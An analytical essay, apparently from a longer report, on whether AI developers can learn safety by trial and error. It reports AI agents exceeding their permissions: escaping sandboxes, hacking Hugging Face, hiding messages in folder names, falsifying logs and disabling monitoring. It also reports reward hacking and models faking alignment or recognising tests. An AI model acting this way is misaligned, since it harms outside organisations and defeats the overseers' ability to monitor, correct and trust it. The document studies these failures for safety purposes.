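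### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers may find and correct a model's errors and still learn little about the system that uses it. In *Unsafe at Any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmark scores, including those for "safety", "bias" and "alignment", describe only one component of a system. They think good scores are necessary, but that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its scores.

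One example is a model that American health care providers used to choose which patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients' care cost far less than that of white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could do this. The harm was also hard to observe because patients were missing out on help, which did not look like an accident.

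Companies often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Kroll and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take, and a nurse who gets the blame for missing the error. If an investigation stops at blaming the nurse, the developer learns no more than aircraft designers did when investigators blamed the pilot.

The developer of a general-purpose model can fairly say that it cannot test the model in every hospital, bank and school that might use it. The organisation that deploys the model then usually has to test the whole system. Kroll and colleagues think this can be done, because they reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety methods. For example, software tools already keep a history of every version automatically, although developers seldom record the reasons for their decisions as carefully.

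### Agents, speed and copies

Maas applies Perrow's normal accident theory to AI. He considers many AI systems interactively complex, because operators can only infer what is happening inside them, and tightly coupled, because they act too fast for people to step in. He points to flash crashes caused by trading programs and fears a military equivalent. He shares Perrow's doubts about added safety devices, partly because people trust automatic systems too much. In the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after operators accepted the system's mistaken requests out of habit.

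Maas concludes that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. Like Perrow's chart, this is a judgement, not a measurement, and Maas makes exceptions. When a court uses an algorithm to help decide sentences, people act on its output slowly enough that they could notice errors. In health care and transport, all the organisations have an interest in safe operation, so they may be willing to share lessons.

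Williams and Yampolskiy rate each use of AI separately, which avoids Perrow's mistake of classifying whole industries. They consider complexity and coupling, as well as how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how easily people can see what is happening, how often anyone checks, and how easily an operator can correct a problem. The ratings are still rough, but they show why the same model can be much more dangerous in one use than another. If a chatbot suggests deleting a folder, the user has time to refuse. An agent with permission to delete folders can do it in a second, and the user can then recover the files only from a backup.

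Tight coupling is partly the deployer's choice. An article on AIhub argues that when an AI system deletes a company's live software, the permissions people gave it are part of the cause. The company could require approval before any irreversible step, add a delay or limit how much an agent can spend. Air traffic controllers similarly loosen coupling by keeping aircraft apart.

These precautions slow AI systems down, and companies often buy agents for their speed. A person who must approve hundreds of actions an hour may end up like the Patriot operators. Traders and armies have a stronger reason to avoid delays, because a faster rival may beat them.

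A deployer also has less control when its agents respond to other companies' agents. The central point of *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) is that small changes in how components interact can produce very different overall effects. If so, an accident in one group of agents may teach little about the next group. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) assumes that systems with similar structures have similar risks, which would let more lessons carry over. Both could be true if only very similar groups behave alike, but then few old accidents would be worth studying.

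Many agents may also be copies of one model. A misleading web page that fools one copy will probably fool the others, so having one copy check another's work is less effective than it seems. Maas therefore recommends a variety of AI designs.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can in principle return every customer to the previous version within minutes. Regulators took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash.

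This advantage is large once the developer knows about the fault, but detection and diagnosis matter far more than the speed of withdrawal. With 900 million conversations a week and a fault that appears in one of every ten million, a withdrawal that took ten minutes would allow about 0.1 more cases on average. If the developer took a month to notice the fault, there would be nearly 400.

Withdrawal has other limits. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights for anyone to download. Withdrawal also does not undo damage. In 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed computers around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets, and the machines still needed restarting. People may also have come to depend on the model. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that operators who have left a task to an AI system lose the skill to take over, and therefore recommend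 a backup without AI wherever operators cannot easily correct the system or take it offline.

### Whether safeguards fail together

AI developers also use several safeguards at once. Like a nuclear plant's barriers, these help much less if one cause can defeat them all. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

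Independent safeguards also help people learn. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous request in a hundred. If they are independent, the second filter will catch 99 of every 100 requests that the first misses, and engineers can study those 99 near misses. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, the first sign of a problem will be an accident.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model to do some or all of the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

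All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly for the supervisor to judge the answers.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour elsewhere, as the insecure code did.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but differently in new situations.

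Dung and Mai thought a combination of two other techniques was more promising. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Together these avoid almost all the conditions, although both depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. More radical proposals avoid more of the problems, but Dung and Mai expect them to make AI systems too expensive or less capable, so companies may not adopt them.

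Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so two techniques could share a vulnerability and still fail on different occasions. Researchers could test this by giving the same difficult cases to models trained in different ways and counting how often they fail together. The study also leaves out testing and monitoring after release, on which iterative alignment relies heavily. It gives good reason to doubt that several similar training methods amount to separate safeguards, but it does not show that all of a company's defences would fail at once.

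### The conditions compared

The verdicts below are for a chatbot whose answers a person reads and for agents that act without anyone reviewing each step.

| Condition | Chatbot | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable design** | Partly met: each version is fixed, but a new one arrives within months | Not met: the model, its tools and the other agents can all change |
| **Tolerable harm** | Met for most everyday uses | Partly met: the possible harm depends on the agents' permissions |
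| **Enough accidents** | Met for common faults that users report | Partly met: common faults appear quickly, but rare interactions do not |
| **Findable causes** | Partly met: replays can find what triggers an error, but often not why training produced it | Partly met: investigators must also recreate the agents' surroundings |
| **Time to fix** | Met once the developer notices the fault, if it controls the model | Not met where agents can do irreversible damage before anyone steps in |

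## Failures that stay hidden or allow no second attempt

A company can learn from a chatbot's mistakes because it notices many of them and is still there to correct them. Some alignment theorists think more capable AI could remove both conditions. A model might misbehave only where nobody notices, or its first serious failure might leave people unable to correct anything. This objection owes little to safety engineering. The Atlas engineers could assume that they would see an explosion and that the Air Force would survive it.

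### How a fault can escape notice

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) mentions two familiar ways the loop could break. AI abilities might jump suddenly, so that developers have to get the first powerful system right without practice, or a model might behave well in tests to deceive its developers. Most of the essay is about simpler problems that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

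Failures can stay hidden because people reward the absence of complaints. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some will fix bugs, but others will find it easier to stop the software from reporting errors, and customers will then have the same trouble with fewer warnings. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works in much the same way. Human raters overlook certain kinds of mistake, so training favours those mistakes, and even a model with modest abilities can end up making them. Wentworth admits that organisations create such incentives all the time and humanity has survived, but he says this is because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

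People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, so testing it never prompts anyone to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol, a real example, made engines run more smoothly, but its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so a laboratory test would not have shown it. Expert advice helps only if people can tell good experts from bad ones. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not easily judge between an adviser who warned that a strange powder would explode and another who called it harmless magic.

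The last problem, which Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error improves only what people can measure. It can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check, but teaching a machine to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder. Failure to meet a hard-to-measure goal may still leave some evidence, though. The health care model that judged patients' needs by the cost of their past care had a flaw of this kind, and researchers found it by comparing patients with equivalent conditions.

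Wentworth wants researchers to concentrate on these cases. Suppose the loop could work in 80 per cent of possible futures, and haste or carelessness causes disaster in 5 per cent of those. Suppose it cannot work in the other 20 per cent, and half of them end in disaster. The first group then contributes 4 percentage points of risk and the second contributes 10.

On those numbers Wentworth is right to worry more about the second group, but the first is not negligible, and research on it may be easier because scientists can see whether it works. The Therac-25 and the DC-10 show that people can leave a visible fault uncorrected until it kills someone. Companies also have some influence over which group a failure falls into, because limiting what an agent can do while they study it makes more of its failures survivable.

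### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but he thinks fly-fix-fly will fail at that point because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. He does not think alignment is impossible, and expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound.

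Space engineers face a milder version of the problem. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before going silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could repair the spacecraft, but NASA could build others.

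Yudkowsky has two main reasons for doubting that success with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. First, developers cannot let a model try lethal actions and then correct it, so it has to learn good behaviour in safe conditions and keep it in dangerous ones. Second, some problems may not appear until a model is capable enough to have them, or may come back after an early patch has suppressed them. His example is a model that deliberately looks better behaved than it is. If we guess that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of them will first appear after models have begun to hide things.

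He accepts that researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory. But they would have to foresee every dangerous one, produce it, and find a solution that still works outside the laboratory.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try but denies that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. For example, researchers can study deceptive behaviour in models that are not yet dangerous. Christiano also thinks the point about half the problems arriving late makes little difference, because if developers fail to solve deception, they lose anyway, and if they solve it, they can observe the other problems and work on them.

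That argument is sound if developers can tell that they have solved deception. A method that only made deception harder to detect would look like a solution, and developers would go on to study the remaining problems while the model was still misleading them.

They also disagree about the size of the leap. Christiano expects developers to keep training models as their intelligence gradually increases, so no training method would have to work across one drastic jump. Other defenders of iterative alignment, such as Jan Leike and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also stress gradual progress. But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder for scientists.

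### When the tests have nothing left to teach

In his December 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen argues that gradual progress does not help much if people learn little from each step. The essay is about corrigible AI systems, which accept correction from their developers. Christiano had suggested that developers need not get corrigibility exactly right at first, because a nearly corrigible system would want to become more so and would help them improve it.

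Gillen compares the developers to someone building a new kind of cargo ship, who can test it on a lake as often as they like. The ship must eventually survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Early tests expose leaks, drag and bad reactions to certain loads, and the builder can fix these until the ship passes every test. Most of the work still remains, because repairing only what went wrong on the lake will not make the ship seaworthy. The builder also has to estimate how much stress waves can cause and what salt and rust will do, then strengthen the parts to match.

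For an AI system, the lake corresponds to a laboratory where it has little control. Gillen's storm comes after the system has helped to run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. People sometimes never act on a wish because it seems out of reach, and they may discover how much they want it only when it becomes possible. An AI system could have an aim like that without its developers or the system itself knowing.

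The developers are also worse off than the shipbuilder because they don't know much about how training affects behaviour in conditions far from those in training. When they see a model misbehave, the easiest remedy is to train it on examples of the bad behaviour until it stops. This may remove the cause or only teach the model to pass the tests.

Butler and Finelli found a similar pattern in ordinary software, where each repair left behind faults that took longer to find. The faults they could not find were ones that rarely caused failures. But a ship tested only on a lake might have a weakness that never appears there and appears in every storm.

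Gillen grants that better tools for looking inside models and better theories of training would improve the odds, but he thinks the benefit levels off quickly once the visible problems have gone. A commenter on his essay asked why an AI system could not notice partway through that its aims were changing and tell its developers. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen, although he expects many such changes to be too quick. He also accepted, as a decent analogy, a comment that people often lose their religion in stages.

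This weakens his case, because developers who get warnings partway through can learn from them. Gillen still considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". He based that estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every test and judging how likely each one was, and he admits that a vivid imagination can inflate the result. The ship analogy supports the more modest conclusion that tests need a theory of how real conditions will differ from test conditions. AI developers do not have a good one yet.

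### How correction can hide a fault

Developers who correct only the misbehaviour they observe can end up with hidden misbehaviour. Yudkowsky gives the example of a detector that looks for signs of bad intentions in a model's internal activity. Training the model until the detector finds nothing partly encourages better intentions and partly encourages bad intentions that are harder to detect.

In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that it matters whether developers train a model against the detector or keep it out of training and use it only to check whether their method has worked.

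Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 100 models with a dangerous hidden aim, and a detector flags 90 of them and no safe models. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are dangerous, or about 1.1 per cent. If they instead train the 90 until the detector stops flagging them, and this removes the aim from half of them, 55 of the 1,000 models are still dangerous and now undetected. That is 5.5 per cent, about five times the rate after discarding.

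Discarding models is not a complete answer either. If every run produced a dangerous model, the one in ten that passed would all be dangerous. But the developers would have discarded the other nine, and should realize from this that something was wrong with their method. Carlsmith also warns that repeated validation can select for hidden faults, though more slowly.

None of this could happen to an Atlas missile. Liquid oxygen behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is in the silo. A repair may fail or cause a new fault, but it does not teach the missile to pass inspections, whereas an AI system adapts to whatever its makers check. The people who work on a missile do respond to inspection. Lockheed Martin's quality engineers checked the Milstar constants by looking for signatures, and the signed form contained a wrong number.

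Measurements show that leading AI models can also sometimes tell tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. This does not prove that the awareness makes them behave better, and a model might even behave worse in a test because it takes the scenario for fiction.

Evaluation awareness can still make good results less informative. If a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, its rate of misbehaviour is below 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. But if it recognises nine tests out of ten, and always behaves well when it does, only 300 tests count and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

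### How large the gap might be

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which illustrates his intuitions and contains no data, he writes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough for the more dangerous work that people now give them. Dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, are still problems. But he sees no very significant scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, so he thinks developers can use some models to monitor others.

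Barak's critics objected that he was confusing the misalignment people had detected with all the misalignment there was. One pointed out that companies will keep training against whatever misbehaviour they see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. Barak replied with more graphs. In the one he thinks most likely, observed and actual alignment differ because monitors miss things and models may recognise tests, but the gap is limited. In another, models are already pursuing hidden goals and people find out too late.

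The absence of observed scheming fits both graphs, so its value as evidence depends on how good the monitors are. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and the monitors find nothing. The chance falls to about 11 per cent if the monitors would catch a schemer half the time, but only to about 19 per cent if they would catch one 5 per cent of the time. Barak himself says that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

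Carlsmith treats the gap as a scientific problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes." Developers must use a model's behaviour in situations where it cannot do serious harm to predict how it will behave where it can. He would first get the model to follow instructions in safe situations, then make sure it isn't faking. If both steps succeed, developers can study how its behaviour changes between safe situations without the model trying to mislead them.

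He gives the example of an AI system that must not press a button for extra computing power, even though the extra power would help with almost any task. The developers want to know whether it will leave the button alone when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. They can train it with fans of some other teams, then test it on fans of teams left out of the training. If it never presses the button, they can be fairly confident that it won't with Dolphins fans either.

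Carlsmith recognises that this example is easy because one group of fans is much like another, whereas a system's first real chance to seize power might differ from everything before it. Developers could try to convince a model that a fake chance was real, but a model cleverer than they are might not be fooled. He also suggests making a model more capable only where it has no dangerous options, then testing it again before giving it any, much as self-driving cars are released in stages. Safe situations become scarcer as models improve, however, since a system that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous on most computers.

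Even so, he thinks developers need each generation of models to behave well enough to help with the next, and don't have to make one leap from today's models to superintelligence. That means several critical tries, each of which could go wrong, although success with one would be evidence about the next. He is very worried about models faking good behaviour, and thinks behavioural tests alone may not rule it out.

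### What researchers could check

Several premises in this dispute can be tested. Researchers can find out whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, changes its behaviour. They can make the same test look more or less like ordinary use, or alter the internal activity linked to recognising a test, and compare the results. If the model misbehaves more when it no longer recognises the tests, its good results were partly due to that awareness.

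Researchers can test whether correction removes faults or hides them by using model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a known fault. One team could plant a hidden aim, and another could train away its visible signs. The first team would then check whether the aim was still there, using a trigger the second team had never seen. The same experiment would show how often monitors catch a planted fault of that kind, the rate on which Barak's argument depends, but not how often they would catch a fault that arose on its own in a more capable model.

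Gillen's claim that visible faults run out before the important ones is harder to test, but developers could start by writing down, before each release, how they expect the new model to behave in untested conditions. They could later compare these predictions with what happened. Accurate predictions across several generations would count against Gillen, while repeated surprises from faults that no earlier model had shown would support him and Yudkowsky.

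No experiment can safely establish whether a failure would be beyond recovery. People have to judge that from what a system can do, what access it has and how quickly someone could stop it. Wentworth's point about measurement is only partly empirical, because people must decide what they want before they can ask whether a system provides it.

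## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the loop

Researchers still disagree about how many faults AI developers cannot see, but in 2026 the developers could see many. AI agents repeatedly got out of the environments in which companies were training and testing them, and the companies investigated, made repairs and ran the agents again. OpenAI's incidents are the best documented, because the company published a timeline of one of them that is accurate to the minute.

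### Three warnings and a repair

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many of the sandboxes had no internet access. It connected them to Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, so that agents could install software.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and agents began using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that made Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed some of this around that time.

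On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of Artifactory. ExploitGym is a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders discovered that the agents had administrator access only after the crash.

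OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the password that the agents had shared and blocked the flaws it knew about. The new server came online early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild. They soon had a new message board too, with messages hidden in folder names.

The repair closed the old route, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But OpenAI had repaired a server, and part of the fault was in the model. The main model involved was trained while the earlier message board and internet route existed. Training had also rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and OpenAI later found that this behaviour had increased during one of the model's training runs.

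### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using flaws that nobody had known about and passwords that users had exposed by accident. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

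Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and on 20 July they connected the two events. The attack had wound down a week earlier, after many of the agents' runs ended and without anyone at OpenAI stopping it.

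Much of the trouble came from impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that they were trying to find the solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely supports METR and adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. The motive affects the repair, because hiding the answers better would not deter an agent that already has the answer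 and wants to fool the scorer. Teaching models to stop and report a broken task, which OpenAI is now trying to do, might help in either case.

### Anthropic's cases and OpenAI's September incident

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. A malicious software package made by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September.

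After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some training, tightened isolation and expanded monitoring. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out again and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* is based on a lawsuit that California filed in November, and no court has tested its allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

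| Incident | Developer learned | Harm | Cause named | Change made | Did something similar follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents reach the internet in training, 26 May** | Late May | Agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts | A flaw in Artifactory; tasks that needed unreachable files | None until July | Yes, in June |
| **OpenAI agents take control of Artifactory, 26 June** | 27 June | The server crashed | Another flaw; a shared password | Rebuilt the server | Yes, within two days |
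| **OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July** | 20 July | Stolen passwords, code and data | Cheating, impossible tasks, agents' messages, missing safeguards | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, a training pause | Yes, on 20 September |
| **Anthropic models break into three organisations, from April** | By 30 July | Unauthorised access; malicious software on 15 systems | Wrongly configured tests | Paused some tests and training | A fourth case, disclosed in September |
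| **OpenAI agent contacts a chatbot, 20 September** | Within minutes | Unauthorised use of an outside service | A way round an internet filter | A wider pause | Unclear |

OpenAI's dates show where it lost time:

| Incident | From the start until staff noticed | From then until staff acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet access in training** | A few days at most | About five weeks |
| **Control of Artifactory** | 1 day | 8 days |
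| **Attack on Hugging Face** | 8 days | Under 6 hours, but the attack was over |
| **Outside chatbot** | Minutes | 2 hours |

In May and June, staff noticed the problem quickly and did little about it. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although a team had seen it in May and the June responders had identified it. The Babcock & Wilcox memo about Davis-Besse stalled in much the same way.

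OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which another model reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using this incident, so it would be surprising if the monitoring missed the same incident. Staff also had an alert on 27 June and let the test run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

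Even 30 minutes may be too long. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and 29 minutes later the company's production passwords appeared on the message board. If the September alert counted as severe, staff also took four times as long as the rule allows. OpenAI is working on systems that would stop a run automatically.

### Before or after the repairs

A company that discovers an incident late was bad at observing but may now be better at it, while an incident that happens after a repair shows that the repair did not work or did not cover enough.

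The large totals in the press mix the two. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public. The state's examples include incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation and on Australian government websites. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past agent runs, so it was bound to find more cases even if its repairs were working perfectly. The gap between 80 and 27 is better evidence of poor disclosure than of failed repairs. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

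Anthropic's fourth case is evidence against its repairs only if the incident happened after them, and the date of disclosure does not show whether it did. The same is true of OpenAI's October announcement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The return to the internet on 8 July and the escape on 20 September are the two OpenAI incidents that we can firmly place after a repair, and in both cases the repair failed to keep agents in. The September escape did much less harm and OpenAI noticed it far sooner, so the company had learned something. It had become better at detecting escapes but still could not reliably prevent them, and two cases are too few to show whether prevention is improving.

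### Cheap lessons or a slow loop

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that we should expect and even welcome incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988, apparently to measure the size of the internet. A bug made the worm spread far faster than he intended, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

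Administrators who mostly did not know one another worked out a defence overnight. The first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, was announced five weeks later with four part-time staff. The worm was an accident that did little damage, and it led people to prepare for deliberate attacks. On this view, governments should build the capacity to respond to escaped agents rather than ban whole categories of experiment.

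The Hugging Face attack also did fairly little damage. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the tests. But the agents also obtained passwords for its production databases, messaging system and cloud accounts. The damage stayed small mainly because the agents were pursuing a test score. Someone who wanted to ruin the company could have done far more harm with the same access.

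Perrow's label "normal accident" fits only partly. Nobody had planned for agents to communicate through a package server, which fits, but Perrow meant systems that leave people no time to step in, and OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in.

The commentary also wrongly says that the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

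Others think the loop is running too slowly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. The state has an interest in showing that OpenAI ignored warnings, but OpenAI's own timeline supports much of the charge. In the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

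Both readings can be partly right, because a lesson learned with little harm is useful only if people act on it before the next accident. OpenAI had such lessons in late May, on 27 June and on 4 July. It acted on the third, but agents got around the repair in two days. The response to the Morris worm was also slow. Much of the world still had no response teams when the Melissa virus struck in 1999, and the FAI commentary itself says that we do not have two decades this time.

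The best evidence for OpenAI's defenders is its response once it took the problem seriously. It paused the reinforcement learning of models meant for release and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These pauses were the equivalent of grounding a fleet. The Press Trust of India reported that, after the September escape, OpenAI announced a pause in all other tool-using work on its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

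OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company learned of the fault from a test and kept it from reaching the public. But most of the year's known escapes happened during training and testing, so holding back a release would not have prevented them. Testing an agent that can break out of the test exposes other people to risk before anyone has decided to release it, even though engineers usually consider testing the safe way to learn.

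OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) partly supports him, reporting unauthorised actions by both companies' models in security tests. If the problem is common to the industry, one company's repairs will not be enough, and the others need to be able to learn from its investigation.

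### What investigators would need to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. It sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, which come from how developers trained and built the agent; contextual factors, such as its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent understands a situation or decides what to do.

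The Hugging Face attack had causes of all three kinds. Training had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which is a system factor. The impossible tasks and the shared server were contextual factors. One agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent made the cognitive error of treating this as authorisation and carried on. Some other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

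Ezell and colleagues say investigators need three kinds of information to find such causes: logs of the agent's activity, including its reasoning; documentation of the system and access to it; and details of the tools it used. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack the sensitive parts of this information, because companies contribute to them voluntarily.

METR's investigators had unusually good access to evidence of how the agents behaved. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and they spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The incidents in training and OpenAI's own response were outside their remit.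 Outsiders could therefore check how the agents behaved in July, but the public has mostly OpenAI's word for why training had produced such agents and why staff let the June test continue.

The transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Some of the logs were also false, because agents had worked out how to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its own scorers and monitors read. Unlike crash investigators, who can assume that an aircraft did not alter its flight recorder, investigators of AI agents need a second record that the agents cannot reach.

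Yudkowsky's warning about training a model against a detector applies to agents' written reasoning too. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led some of them to hide the cheating.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which outside researchers could run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model would be expensive, but it would test a proposed cause directly, which nobody could do for the switch that AECL blamed in Hamilton.

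In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

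## Hazard analysis and safety cases for AI

METR studied OpenAI's agents after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Safety engineers in Leveson's tradition want AI developers to look for hazards and show that they have controlled them before a training run or release. Roel Dobbe argued for bringing this discipline to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Researchers including Rismani and colleagues (2024) and Mylius (2025) have since begun applying Leveson's method, STPA, to AI. Mylius focused on how a company might lose proprietary information.

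The critics think AI developers put too much of their effort into the model. Kroll and colleagues criticize alignment training, red-teaming and filters on the same grounds as they do benchmark scores, and add that developers leave front-line staff and users to deal with the remaining danger.

### Who may stop the agents

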